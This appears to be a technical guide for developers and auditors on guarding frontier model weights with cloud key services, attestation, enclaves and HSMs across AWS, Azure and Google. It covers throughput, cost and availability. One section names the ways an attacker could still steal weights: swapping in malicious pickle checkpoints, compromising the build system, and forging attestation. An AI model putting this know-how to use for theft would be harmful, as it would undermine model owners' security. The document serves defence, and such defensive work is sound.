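A developer on Azure can limit the damage from a leaked key by creating a separate exportable key for each checkpoint. Each exported key then unwraps only one data key, so leaking it is about as bad as leaking a data key on AWS. The developer should also withhold the ordinary unwrap permission from every account, because the release policy governs only the export. They should also confirm that a request without an attestation token fails.

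The Azure release policy needs the same care as an AWS key policy. If it checks only the type of enclave, any program running in that type of enclave could qualify. One of the samples in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks who signed the enclave, which has the same weakness as checking PCR8. Preventing later edits is simpler on Azure, where the developer can mark a release policy as immutable.

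Azure Managed HSM also has a feature called key attestation, which proves that a key is in a certified HSM, according to Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation*. An auditor can't use it to learn anything about the machines that request the key.

### Google attaches the condition to credentials

On Google Cloud, the permission system checks the attestation before the key service receives a request. The developer packages the loading program to run in Confidential Space, a hardened operating system on a confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud Attestation verifies the machine and issues a signed token. The program presents the token to a workload identity pool, a set of rules for exchanging outside credentials for Google ones. In Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, the program uses this pool to access the encrypted data and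 decrypt it.

Attestation determines which programs get the credential, which they then use to call Cloud KMS like any other caller. Cloud KMS returns the data key over the usual encrypted connection, without the extra layer of encryption that AWS KMS adds for the enclave. A flaw that leaked the credential could therefore let a thief unwrap the data key on another machine until the credential expired. An auditor should find out how long these credentials last and which networks they can be used from.

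This arrangement is more flexible than AWS's because other systems can accept the tokens. Google Cloud says a program in Confidential Space can present one to AWS's permission system, so a developer could run a model on Google's machines and keep its root key in AWS. AWS KMS wouldn't check the machine, since it accepts only Nitro documents, so the developer would have to require an approved machine in AWS's rules for issuing credentials.

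The verifier can also be another company. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed a version of Confidential Space in which Intel issues the token, so Google doesn't have to vouch for its own machines. But a valid token doesn't always prove that a machine passed every check. According to Intel, in a preview of this service, a token named the software as CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE only if the machine passed two verifications. A machine that failed either one could still receive a token that said "GCE" instead. A developer who accepted any token signed by Intel would have released the key to those machines too.

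### Dedicated HSMs and custom key stores

Google's attestation condition should also work with single-tenant keys, because it applies to the credential and the single-tenant service uses the same permission check as the shared one. The developer should test this before buying, because if it doesn't work, the dedicated HSM would lack a control that the shared service offers.

AWS is less clear about whether attested requests work with custom key stores. The root key is in the developer's CloudHSM cluster or an external HSM, but AWS KMS still receives each request and returns each reply, so it could in principle check the attestation and encrypt the result to the enclave. AWS's *Key stores* gives five examples of features that custom key stores lack, including asymmetric keys and automatic rotation, and attestation isn't one of them. AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores* states that replies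 have the same fields as those for other symmetric keys. Both pages suggest that attested requests work, but neither confirms it.

A developer can use a test key to check whether a custom key store enforces these restrictions. An attested request from the approved enclave should return an empty plaintext field and a result that only the enclave can decrypt. A request with no attestation should fail, as should one from an altered image. If any test gives a different result, the developer would probably be safer with the standard key store, because credential theft is a much better documented danger than an attack through a shared HSM. AWS says that custom key stores aren't more secure and recommends them only where regulations require them.

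Developers who connect directly to AWS CloudHSM have to build the attestation check themselves. The HSM authenticates a crypto user by password, and the PKCS#11 decrypt command has no field for an attestation document. The usual solution would be a broker, a program that holds the password, verifies each machine's attestation, and only then asks the HSM to decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that validating attestation documents correctly is a difficult engineering task. The broker also handles every data key, so it needs its own enclave or equally strict protection. The same applies to Azure Cloud HSM.

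Unlike AWS KMS, a broker can check that an attestation document was made for a particular request by issuing a fresh random number, or nonce, each time. AWS KMS ignores the document's nonce field and accepts any document less than five minutes old, so someone on the host could copy a document and attach it to a different request. They couldn't read the reply, but might use it to confuse the enclave. Google Cloud describes the nonce option for systems that validate Confidential Space tokens themselves.

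The developer could instead store the CloudHSM password encrypted under a key in AWS KMS, and have AWS KMS release the password only to the approved enclave. The enclave would then connect directly to CloudHSM. AWS's hosts would handle the password but not the data key, so the security of the dedicated HSM would again depend on the shared service.

| Service | What checks the attestation | What the machine receives |
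|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS KMS | A data key, encrypted to the machine |
| AWS KMS with a custom key store | Probably AWS KMS; test it | Probably the same |
| Azure Key Vault Premium, Managed HSM | The key service, using a token from an attestation service | An exportable root key, encrypted to the machine |
| Google Cloud KMS, shared | Google's permission system | A credential for requesting data keys |
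| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Probably Google's permission system; test it | Probably the same |
| AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM, used directly | The developer's own software | Whatever that software returns |

Microsoft's secure key release can't apply to a root key in an external HSM connected to Managed HSM, because Microsoft never has that key to export.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider running a key service inside the loading enclave, so that the key never leaves it. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. On that reading, none of the services in the table would be enough for those levels, since all of them create and keep the root key outside the enclave. A serious practical drawback is that many enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may last only as long as the enclave keeps running.

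### When a storage service decrypts the files

Cloud storage can also use the root key to decrypt files for whoever reads them. The clouds differ in whose permission this requires:

| Storage service | Identity that needs permission on the root key | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | The reader, on whose behalf S3 calls AWS KMS | Permission on both the file and the root key |
| Google Cloud Storage | A service agent, an account that Google runs for the project | Permission on the file |
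| Azure Storage | A managed identity attached to the storage account | Permission on the file |

So on Google and Azure, the key service receives a request from the storage service and can't identify the machine requesting the weights. S3's request to AWS KMS includes the reader's identity but not an attestation document from the reader's enclave. If the key policy requires attestation for every decryption, S3 can't read the files. If the developer makes an exception for S3, anyone with the reader's credentials can get the weights without an enclave.

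Google offers a partial workaround. The developer can grant read access to the files only through the workload identity pool, so a machine must pass attestation before Cloud Storage decrypts anything for it. Cloud Storage would still handle the readable weights, and an administrator could still grant another account access to the files.

A dedicated HSM doesn't change any of this. AWS's *KMS keys in a CloudHSM key store* confirms that other AWS services can use keys in a custom key store, though AWS rules out high-volume work with S3. The storage service still decrypts the weights, even though the root key stays in the developer's own HSM. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the files before upload, and can still let the storage service add its own encryption on top if an auditor requires it.

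### What an attacker can still exploit

Attestation proves that a machine runs the approved program, but that program may have flaws. The most exposed part of a weight loader is the code that reads the weight files, because they come from storage that an intruder may control. An intruder who can also call GenerateDataKey on the root key can encrypt a malicious file under a new data key, then replace the real checkpoint and its encrypted data key with the new pair. The enclave will decrypt the malicious file without an error. Loading some checkpoint formats, including Python's pickle, can run code contained in the file, and that code would run inside an enclave that can request the real data key.

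To defend against such swaps, Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave choose the encryption context (the labels that must match at decryption) instead of accepting it from the host, and that the root key's full identifier be built into the enclave. It also recommends that the developer revoke other accounts' permission to create or encrypt data keys after the initial setup. For weights, it would help to sign each checkpoint and have the loader verify the signature before it parses anything.

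The approved program might also be malicious from the start. An intruder in the build system could add code that copies the weights, and the developer would then approve the measurement of the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two teams compile the same source separately and compare the results.

Accelerators are the largest gap for frontier models. A Nitro enclave has no GPU, so a developer who decrypts weights there has to send them out of the enclave to run the model at any useful speed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of extending the protection:

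- The accelerator has its own protected environment, as Nvidia's H100 does. It can obtain the key and decrypt the weights itself, or an enclave on the main processor can decrypt them and encrypt them again for the accelerator.
- The accelerator has no such environment, but only the enclave can use it. The simplest version treats the entire virtual machine as the enclave, as an instance attested with NitroTPM does. This brings the operating system and its services inside the boundary, where a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The weights also travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

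Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the connections between accelerators, although a frontier model usually spans many of them. Support for confidential computing also varies by chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs don't yet have it. A developer who uses several kinds of chip should ask each manufacturer whether its chips support it, since a thief can target the least protected ones.

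Finally, an attacker who extracted the hardware's signing key, as WireTap did with SGX, could forge an attestation and make a laptop pass for an approved enclave. TEE.fail also worked against Intel TDX, which underlies some of Google's confidential machines. The attacker would still need valid credentials and a copy of the encrypted data key. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest also keeping the key service offline except during planned loads. A developer using AWS KMS could approximate this by disabling the root key between loads, so that even a perfect forgery would fail for most of the day.

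## Estimating throughput and cost for a large checkpoint

The key service handles only data keys, not the weights, so its workload doesn't depend on the size of the checkpoint. A 4 TB file under one data key needs one unwrap, the same as a 4 KB file. A developer can estimate the workload by counting the data keys and the machines that request them.

### Counting unwraps

If H hosts each unwrap k data keys, and the key service can perform R unwraps per second, the number of unwraps and the time they take are

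N = H × k and T = N / R

A 4 TB checkpoint might be split into 4,096 files, or shards, of just under 1 GB each, with a separate data key for every shard. Reading every shard once would then take 4,096 unwraps, or about four seconds at an assumed rate of 1,000 per second.

A fleet that serves the model to users needs far more unwraps. Suppose one copy of the model occupies 64 hosts and each host loads 64 shards, so 10,000 hosts run about 156 copies. In a cold start, such as after an outage, all the hosts load at once and the key service must perform 10,000 × 64 = 640,000 unwraps. That takes 64 seconds at 10,000 unwraps per second, or 640 seconds (nearly 11 minutes) at 1,000 per second.

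The accelerators are idle during the wait. At an illustrative $20 an hour per host, 10,000 hosts cost about $56 a second, so a 640-second delay could waste up to $35,600.

The easiest way to shorten the delay is to change the file layout. Each host reads the same 64 shards every time, so the developer can encrypt that slice of the checkpoint under one data key. A cold start then needs 10,000 unwraps instead of 640,000. A thief who copies the data key from one host's memory can still decrypt only a sixty-fourth of the weights, whereas a single key for the whole checkpoint would expose all of them. The key policy also has to stop hosts from requesting the keys to other slices. Software can reduce the number of calls further by caching data keys and reusing them.

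Shard keys should be encrypted and stored beside the files, even when the developer has a dedicated HSM. Microsoft limits an Azure Managed HSM instance to 5,000 keys, which is too few to hold the shard keys of two such checkpoints.

### Published limits

Providers publish two kinds of limit. A quota is a limit the provider sets on an account, project or vault so that no customer can overload a shared service. The provider can often raise it on request. Device capacity is the rate the hardware can sustain, and only more or faster hardware will increase it.

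The table converts both kinds to unwraps per second. Every figure comes from a provider, and none is an independent measurement.

| Service | Kind of limit | Symmetric root key | RSA-2048 root key | Time for 640,000 unwraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | Adjustable quota per account and region | 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 | 1,000 | 64, 32 or 6.4 seconds; RSA 10 min 40 s |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | Adjustable quota per project and region | 500 | 33 | 21 min; RSA 5 h 20 min |
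| Azure Key Vault Premium | Quota per vault and region | Not offered | 200 | RSA 53 min |
| AWS KMS with a CloudHSM key store | Fixed quota per key store | 1,800 | Not offered | 5 min 56 s |
| AWS CloudHSM, two HSMs | Device capacity | Not published | About 2,000 | RSA 5 min 20 s |
| Azure Managed HSM, one partition working | Device capacity | 2,200 | 1,100 | 4 min 51 s; RSA 9 min 42 s |
| Azure Cloud HSM, one partition working | Device capacity | 10,000 | 1,100 | 64 seconds; RSA 9 min 42 s |
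| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Device capacity | Not published | Not published | Needs a load test |

AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default AWS KMS limit of 100,000 symmetric requests per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. The limit is 20,000 in six other regions, including Ohio, Frankfurt and Tokyo, and 10,000 in the rest. AWS doubled these defaults on 22 July 2024 (AWS, 2024), so older guides give lower figures. Some of the worked examples on AWS's quota page are also out of date.

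Google counts each operation against a quota measured in tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas*, the default for HSM keys since 16 February 2026 has been 3,000,000 tokens per minute in each region. A symmetric decryption uses 100 tokens and an RSA-2048 decryption uses 1,500, so the default allows 500 symmetric decryptions or about 33 RSA-2048 decryptions per second. Google Cloud says the default quotas are "significantly below the service capacity", and since October 2024 it has allowed requests for HSM keys to exceed the quota as long as the system isn't overloaded.

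Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* lists a limit of 2,000 operations on RSA-2048 HSM keys in any ten seconds, for each vault in each region. A developer can spread the load over several vaults, but Microsoft says the limit for the whole subscription is five times the limit for one vault. That would be 1,000 operations per second, but an example on the same page gives 500, so the developer should confirm the figure before relying on it.

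The table's figures for Azure's two dedicated services assume that only one of each service's three partitions is working. Microsoft says Managed HSM's throughput can be up to three times as high with all three working, or about 6,600 symmetric unwraps per second. In the China cloud edition of its capacity guidance, Microsoft considers it safe to plan for two working partitions, but advises planning for one if the developer needs a guaranteed rate. Microsoft measured these rates under ideal conditions, using the same key for every request. Spreading the requests over many root keys would lower the rate.

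AWS publishes RSA and elliptic-curve signing rates for CloudHSM but no decryption rates. RSA signing and decryption both use the private key and require similar computation, so the signing rate is a reasonable estimate of the RSA decryption rate. On the current hsm2m.medium type, AWS reports about 2,000 RSA-2048 signatures per second with two HSMs, 3,000 with three and 5,000 with six. Symmetric decryption should be faster. Microsoft rates Azure Cloud HSM, which also uses Marvell hardware, at 10,000 symmetric unwraps per second and 1,100 with RSA-2048. The ratio may differ on CloudHSM, so a developer would need to measure it.

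Google doesn't publish a rate for its single-tenant service. Its old quota table exempted single-tenant keys from the HSM quotas, and the new one lists no exemption. With or without an exemption, a customer's partitions have finite capacity.

### Why RSA root keys are slower

To unwrap a data key with RSA, the HSM must raise a very large number to a very large power, whereas a symmetric unwrap applies a fast cipher to a few dozen bytes. With the usual method, doubling an RSA key's length multiplies the work by about eight. Throughput falls by almost that factor in Microsoft's figures for Managed HSM, from 1,100 unwraps per second with a 2,048-bit key to 160 with a 4,096-bit key.

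This is a drawback of allowing the machine that prepares a checkpoint to encrypt data keys but not decrypt them. It is most severe on Azure Key Vault Premium, where one vault allows 25 RSA-4096 operations per second. At that rate, the cold start would take more than seven hours with separate shard keys and under seven minutes with one data key per slice.

With secure key release on Azure, each host requests the root key once and then unwraps any number of data keys in its own memory, so 10,000 hosts make only 10,000 requests even if each shard has its own key. If Key Vault Premium counts a release like any other operation on an RSA-2048 key, one vault would need 50 seconds to handle them. Microsoft's throughput tables for Managed HSM don't include a rate for releases.

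### The cold start on shared and dedicated hardware

Dedicated hardware can be slower. In Northern Virginia, AWS KMS's default quota would allow the 640,000 unwraps in 6.4 seconds. If the developer moved the root key to a CloudHSM key store, the same calls to AWS KMS would take almost six minutes, because AWS limits each such store to 1,800 requests per second and won't raise the limit. The shared service uses a large pool of HSMs, while the key store uses only the few that the developer rents.

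On Azure, the dedicated service is faster. Managed HSM would finish in under five minutes with one working partition and a symmetric root key, compared with 53 minutes for a single Key Vault Premium vault. On Google, the result depends on how busy the shared service is. The cold start would take 21 minutes if Google enforced the default quota strictly, but Google might let the whole burst through. A developer shouldn't count on that after a regional outage, when many other customers are likely to be restarting too.

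With one data key per slice, these differences become much smaller. The 10,000 unwraps take a tenth of a second at AWS KMS's highest quota, 5.6 seconds through a CloudHSM key store, 4.5 seconds on one Managed HSM partition and 20 seconds at Google's default. Even a single Key Vault Premium vault takes 50 seconds. A developer who lays out the files this way can choose between shared and dedicated hardware without worrying much about throughput.

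### Latency and logins

In a large cold start, hosts spend most of their time waiting for capacity, so throughput, rather than the latency of each request, determines how long the whole fleet waits. Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports both measures from the vendor's own laboratory test of its key manager for AWS external key stores, using one HSM and ten simulated users. The system completed 548 operations per second, and 90% of them took no more than 22.66 milliseconds. A host that made 64 such requests one after another would finish in about a second and a half.

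The network delays in the Thales laboratory were under a millisecond, so an external HSM in another city would respond more slowly. The host can compensate by sending requests in parallel. With 20 simulated users, the laboratory system completed 843 operations per second.

Hosts that connect directly to CloudHSM also have to log in, and AWS's signing rates don't show how long that takes. *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* describes significant delays when many clients logged in at once, as they do in a cold start. It comes from HashiCorp, which makes software that stores passwords and keys and sees such problems through its customers. AWS released a firmware fix in December 2025. Clusters created before 20 December need their users' passwords reset as well, so an auditor should check the cluster's creation date and whether the passwords have been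 reset.

A useful load test therefore includes logins and runs from many hosts. AWS obtained its published rates with a Java program on one small server. *Client SDK 3* describes an AWS measuring tool called pkpspeed, but the tool belongs to an older generation of client software, so developers using the current generation may have to write their own test.

### What happens at the limit

A service at its limit rejects excess requests, which is called throttling. AWS KMS returns a throttling error, Google Cloud KMS returns RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED, and Azure Key Vault returns HTTP status 429. CloudHSM returns a message that its HSMs are busy or throttled. Microsoft says that Managed HSM doesn't throttle cryptographic operations, so requests to an overloaded pool would probably slow down or time out.

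The loading software then has to retry, and careless retries make the overload much worse. Suppose all 640,000 requests arrive in the first second at a service that answers 10,000 per second, and every host repeats its rejected requests one second later. The hosts would send 20.8 million requests to get 640,000 answers. Microsoft tells customers to use exponential back-off, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps the hosts from retrying at the same moment. The developer could also avoid the overload by starting the hosts in groups. At 10,000 unwraps per second and 64 keys per host, the service can handle about 156 new hosts per second.

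AWS KMS accepts an attestation document for only five minutes, so a loader that keeps retrying for longer must get a new one from its hardware. Otherwise, its requests will fail even after the service has capacity again.

Other work in the same account can also use up the quota. AWS counts all requests in an account and region that use the same type of key toward one quota, including those that its storage and database services make for the customer. If a data-processing job makes 6,000 symmetric requests per second in a region with a quota of 10,000, the cold start gets the remaining 4,000 and takes 160 seconds instead of 64. The cold start could also slow down the job. A developer who encrypts the shards and then has Amazon S3 encrypt them again under a KMS key doubles the number of unwraps, because S3 makes its own decryption request for each file that a host downloads.

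To separate these workloads, the developer needs to know whose quota a request uses. AWS counts a request against the quota of the account that makes it, even if another account owns the root key, so the loading hosts should have their own account. Google counts it against the quota of the project that contains the key, so the root key should have its own project. On Azure, Microsoft recommends a separate vault for each application and region. With a CloudHSM key store, programs that use the cluster directly reduce the capacity available to AWS KMS, which may then throttle requests before they reach 1,800 per second.

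### Monitoring

AWS customers can track their use of the quota in Service Quotas and set an alarm in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, for when it reaches a chosen percentage. But AWS enforces the quota by the second and adds up requests by the minute. A burst of 60,000 requests in one second is six times a quota of 10,000, yet the graph shows no more than 10% utilisation if the rest of the minute is quiet, so the loading software should count throttling errors itself. The limit on a CloudHSM key store doesn't appear in Service Quotas, although AWS publishes CloudWatch metrics for each CloudHSM cluster and each HSM in it.

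Google now reports and enforces its HSM quota by the minute, which removes this mismatch. It scheduled its old metrics for retirement on 31 August 2026, so alarms that still use them need replacing. Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* describes an automatic adjuster that changes a project's quota according to its usage. Google advises new projects that use it to increase their traffic gradually over one or two weeks. A cold start is a sudden burst, so the developer should request a higher quota in advance instead of relying on the adjuster.

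These graphs are for planning capacity and are unlikely to reveal a theft, because unwrapping all 4,096 shard keys uses less than 1% of one minute's quota at 10,000 requests per second. Only the log of individual requests would show the unwrapping.

### Monthly cost

To compare prices, suppose the developer has one root key and performs the full cold start of 640,000 unwraps every day of a 31-day month, for a total of 19.84 million requests. The totals below leave out any network charges and AWS's free allowance of 20,000 requests, which is worth six cents.

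| Service | Region and date of price | Fixed fees | Request fees | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | Northern Virginia, August 2026 | $1.00 | $59.52 | $60.52 |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | No regional variation listed; effective 17 March 2025 | $1.00 | $59.52 | $60.52 |
| AWS CloudHSM, two HSMs | Northern Virginia, August 2026 | $2,380.80 | None | $2,380.80 |
| AWS KMS with a CloudHSM key store, two HSMs | Northern Virginia, August 2026 | $2,381.80 | $59.52 | $2,441.32 |
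| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | No regional variation listed; effective 17 March 2025 | $3,500.00 | None | $3,500.00 |

AWS charges $1 a month for each KMS root key and $0.03 for every 10,000 symmetric requests. Its CloudHSM pricing example uses two HSMs, the minimum it recommends for production, at $1.60 an hour each. For mission-critical work it recommends three, which would cost $3,571.20 for a 31-day month. Six would cost $7,142.40 and increase the RSA rate from 2,000 to 5,000 operations per second, but using one data key per slice shortens the cold start far more and costs nothing. The example doesn't name the HSM type, so the developer should check the price of hsm2m.medium in its own region.

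According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*, a single-tenant instance costs about $4.79 an hour, or $3,500 a month as rounded in Google's examples. The fee covers all operations, up to 15,000 key versions and a cluster of partitions on several HSMs, so the developer doesn't have to pay for extra devices for redundancy.

Azure's prices depend on the agreement, currency and date of purchase, and Microsoft directs customers to its pricing calculator. Microsoft charges for Azure Cloud HSM by the hour for each cluster. A developer comparing it with Managed HSM and Key Vault Premium should get all three quotes for the same region and date.

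Request fees alone would almost never justify dedicated hardware. They would reach the price of two CloudHSM instances only at 793.6 million requests a month, or 40 full cold starts a day. But the fees for dedicated hardware are small next to the other costs of a frontier model. At an illustrative $20 an hour per host, leaving 10,000 hosts idle for 64 seconds costs more than a month of Google's single-tenant service.

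AWS charges the same hourly fee for CloudHSM however little the developer uses the HSMs, and it offers no discount for reserving them in advance. It doesn't charge for a cluster that contains no HSMs, or for storing the cluster's backups. A developer who loads an archived checkpoint once a month could delete the HSMs between loads and recreate them from a backup. Running two HSMs for one day would cost $76.80. Deleting the HSMs between loads would also keep the root key offline most of the time, but it wouldn't suit a fleet whose hosts may restart at any moment.

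### Staff time

Dedicated services also take up staff time. With CloudHSM, the developer's employees have to manage user accounts and passwords, keep the client software up to date and test whether the cluster is large enough. AWS also makes the customer responsible for any new key until the next daily backup, so someone has to verify that the key has reached at least two HSMs. At an illustrative $800 a day, three days of this work each month would cost as much as the HSMs.

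Google's single-tenant service requires less technical work but more coordination. Google Cloud estimates 5 to 30 minutes to create an instance and another 20 to 30 minutes to activate it, not counting the time to collect every administrator's signature. A quorum must then renew the instance at least every 730 days. Administrators may leave the company or lose their control keys in that time, so the developer should register a spare key and check regularly that enough administrators can still sign.

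## Keeping the key service available

An outage of the key service prevents hosts from loading models but doesn't interrupt models that are already running. If 1% of a fleet of 10,000 hosts restarts on an ordinary day, an hour's outage would delay about four of them. But if the same incident also cut power to the hosts, all 10,000 would have to reload. An hour's wait would then waste $200,000 at an illustrative $20 an hour per host, though permanently losing the root key would be far worse.

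### Who has to act when something breaks

Most cloud regions contain several availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres. The services differ mainly in who has to plan for the loss of a zone.

| Service | Who replaces a failed device | Who deals with a failed zone | Customer's regular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS | AWS | None |
| Google Cloud KMS, shared | Google | Google | None |
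| Azure Key Vault Premium | Microsoft | Microsoft, in regions with zones | None |
| Azure Managed HSM | Microsoft | Customer, by adding a second region in advance | Backups and care of the security domain |
| Azure Cloud HSM | Microsoft | Ask Microsoft where the three HSMs are | User accounts and passwords |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Google | Google | Quorum refresh every 120 days |
| AWS CloudHSM | AWS | Customer, by choosing the zones | Cluster size, user accounts and passwords |

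Microsoft puts the three partitions of an Azure Managed HSM pool in separate racks of one data centre and doesn't spread them across zones. While Microsoft's software repairs one partition, the other two handle its requests. All three hold the same data, so the pool loses no keys, but callers may have to retry requests that were in progress. Microsoft also keeps at least two partitions running during routine maintenance. But a power failure across the whole building could stop all three. The shared Key Vault copies its keys across zones automatically and at no extra cost, according to Microsoft's *Reliability in Azure Key Vault*. A developer who moves from Key Vault to a single Managed HSM pool therefore loses protection against a zone failure.

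Google spreads each single-tenant cluster across several zones, and Google Cloud says this gives it the same redundancy as the shared service.

With AWS CloudHSM, the customer chooses the number of HSMs, up to 28, and their availability zones. If an HSM fails, AWS's client software sends requests to the others. For mission-critical work, AWS recommends three HSMs spread over at least two zones. With only two zones, losing one can leave a single HSM. Putting each HSM in its own zone costs the same and leaves two HSMs running if a zone fails.

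CloudHSM customers can also lock themselves out. After a fixed number of failed logins, the HSM locks a crypto user's account until an admin unlocks it. If the developer changes the loading account's password and a few hundred hosts restart with the old one, their failed logins could lock the account for the entire fleet.

### Converting commitments into minutes

A service-level agreement commits the provider to keeping a service available for some percentage of each month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an availability commitment of u permits 43,200 × (1 − u) minutes of downtime, or 21.6 minutes when u is 99.95%.

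| Service | Commitment | Downtime permitted in 30 days | What counts as downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 99.999% | 26 seconds | The share of requests that fail, averaged over five-minute intervals |
| Google Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM, requests by a service account | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | At least five minutes in a row with more than 10% of requests failing |
| Google Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM, requests directly from an application or user | 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | Same |
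| Azure Key Vault | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | Minutes in which every attempt fails |
| Azure Managed HSM, two regions | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | Same, for both pools combined |
| Azure Managed HSM, one region | 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | Minutes in which every attempt fails |
| Azure Cloud HSM | 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | Same |
| AWS CloudHSM, HSMs in two or more zones | 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | Minutes in which every request to every HSM fails |
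| AWS CloudHSM, any other cluster | 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes | Minutes in which every request to the cluster fails |

The Azure figures come from Microsoft's December 2025 agreement, which excludes maintenance that the company announces at least five days ahead.

It is somewhat unclear which of Google's two rates applies to a machine that loads weights, because its software is a customer's application but usually runs under a service account. Bapat and Burke (2025) mention only the 99.95% rate in *Cloud HSM as an encryption key service for Workspace client-side encryption*. A developer should plan for that rate and ask Google to confirm that the commitment covers single-tenant instances.

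The percentages are hard to compare because providers define downtime differently. If half of all requests fail for an hour, AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* counts 30 minutes of downtime, while Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)* counts 60. The agreements for CloudHSM and the three Azure services count none if at least one request succeeds each minute. If 9% of requests failed all month, Google would record no downtime, while AWS KMS would have 91% uptime and AWS would owe the customer a full credit.

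A provider that misses its commitment credits the customer a percentage of the key service's fees against future bills. All three providers make this credit the customer's only remedy. If AWS KMS were down for an hour, a customer with a monthly bill of $60.52 could claim $6.05. If CloudHSM were down for an hour, a customer with a monthly bill of $2,380.80 could claim about $238. Both credits are small compared with the cost of an idle fleet.

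A provider's availability commitment determines when it owes customers credits, but doesn't measure how often the service fails. AWS could miss its 99.999% commitment every month and pay small credits, while a service with a 99.9% commitment could run for years without an outage. The gap between Key Vault's 99.99% and Managed HSM's 99.9% therefore doesn't prove that the dedicated service is ten times less reliable. To measure the failure rate, the developer needs the provider's incident history and a record of its own requests.

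### Recovering from the loss of a region

If a root key is held in only one region and that region goes down, machines in other regions can't use it. AWS KMS offers multi-region keys, which are copies of one root key in several regions. Any copy can unwrap the data key, but each has its own policy, and AWS doesn't offer multi-region keys in custom key stores. In Google's shared service, the customer can create a root key in a location that covers several regions. Such a location can still fail as a whole. *us multiregion* (2022), a copy of a Google incident notice, records almost three hours of elevated errors in Cloud KMS's US multi-region location in March 2022. A single-tenant instance on Google covers only one region.

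Azure Key Vault copies keys to a second region in most cases, but Microsoft decides when to switch to that region, which may take several hours or longer. After the switch, the vault is read-only, though machines can still unwrap data keys. Microsoft's list of operations that work in this state doesn't include secure key release. A developer whose loading machines depend on secure key release should assume that those machines can't get the root key until the first region recovers.

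Managed HSM customers can pay for a second pool in another region. Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM* explains that both pools answer requests and the bill doubles. If one region fails, Azure's routing system sends new requests to the other, and machines that don't cache old addresses should switch within seconds. New keys can take six minutes to reach the second pool. If the developer wrapped a checkpoint's data key with a new root key and the first region failed a minute later, the second pool might not be able to unwrap the data key. Microsoft advises waiting six minutes before using a new key. Some regions, including US East and West Europe, can't host the second pool.

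Without a second pool, the customer has to rebuild the lost one from its security domain, the encrypted file of pool secrets:

1. Create a new Managed HSM in another region.
2. Start it in recovery mode and upload the security domain, using a quorum of the private keys that protect it.
3. Back up the new HSM, which Microsoft requires before a restore.
4. Restore the latest backup of the old HSM.

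The new HSM has a different address, so the developer must also update the software on every loading machine. Microsoft doesn't schedule backups for the customer, and the security domain alone restores only the keys in its initial backup.

On AWS CloudHSM, the developer can copy a cluster's backup to another region and build a new cluster from it. The copy doesn't receive later changes, so the developer needs to repeat this after creating a root key. AWS can't recover lost passwords. If the owner's and admins' passwords are lost but the loading account still works, the developer should use that account to unwrap every data key and encrypt each one under a new root key before anything locks that account too.

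A simpler precaution works with all these services. The developer can encrypt the same data key d under two root keys, r₁ and r₂, in different regions or even different clouds:

- e₁ = Encrypt(r₁, d)
- e₂ = Encrypt(r₂, d)

Either root key can then unlock the checkpoint, and neither has to leave its HSM. The second copy adds only a few dozen bytes per data key. But a thief also needs only one of the root keys, so the standby key must have the same attestation requirement as the primary and the same restrictions on who can change its policy.

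### Google's refresh deadline

Google automatically disables a single-tenant instance unless a quorum of the customer's administrators refreshes it at least every 120 days. Google's documentation has also given this limit as 730 days, so the developer should go by the "disableDate" shown for its own instance.

Suppose an instance with three administrators, two of whom must approve each change, becomes active on 1 January 2027. Its disableDate is 1 May, 120 days later. If the administrators refresh the instance on 1 April, the disableDate moves to 30 July, 120 days after the refresh. They should start the refresh well before the disableDate, in case the proposal expires before two of them have signed.

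If they forget, every root key in the instance stops working on 1 May. According to Google Cloud, the keys still appear as ACTIVE, so a monitoring program that checks only their status won't detect the problem. Two administrators can re-enable the instance, which takes 15 to 30 minutes after they sign. Even if they respond at once, the outage could exceed the 21.6 minutes of downtime a month that Google's 99.95% commitment allows.

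Losing a quorum of control keys is much more serious. If two of the three go missing on 1 February, the remaining administrator can't refresh the instance or register replacements, and Google can't help. The root keys keep working until 1 May, though, which leaves 89 days to unwrap every data key and encrypt it under a root key elsewhere. Moving 40 checkpoints would take 40 unwraps. After 1 May, any checkpoint without another copy of its data key is lost.

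The developer can use the time only if it discovers the loss early, which is a good reason to refresh a month before the deadline. It can also reduce the risk by registering more control keys. If there are n keys, k of them must sign, and each is unavailable with probability p, the chance of having no quorum is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of having too few left is 0.7% when two of three keys are required, 0.1% for three of five and 0.003% for two of five. But with two of five, a thief could use any of ten pairs of keys, compared with three pairs for two of three. These figures also assume that keys are lost independently, which isn't true of tokens kept in the same safe. The same calculation applies to the people who hold the keys to an Azure security domain.

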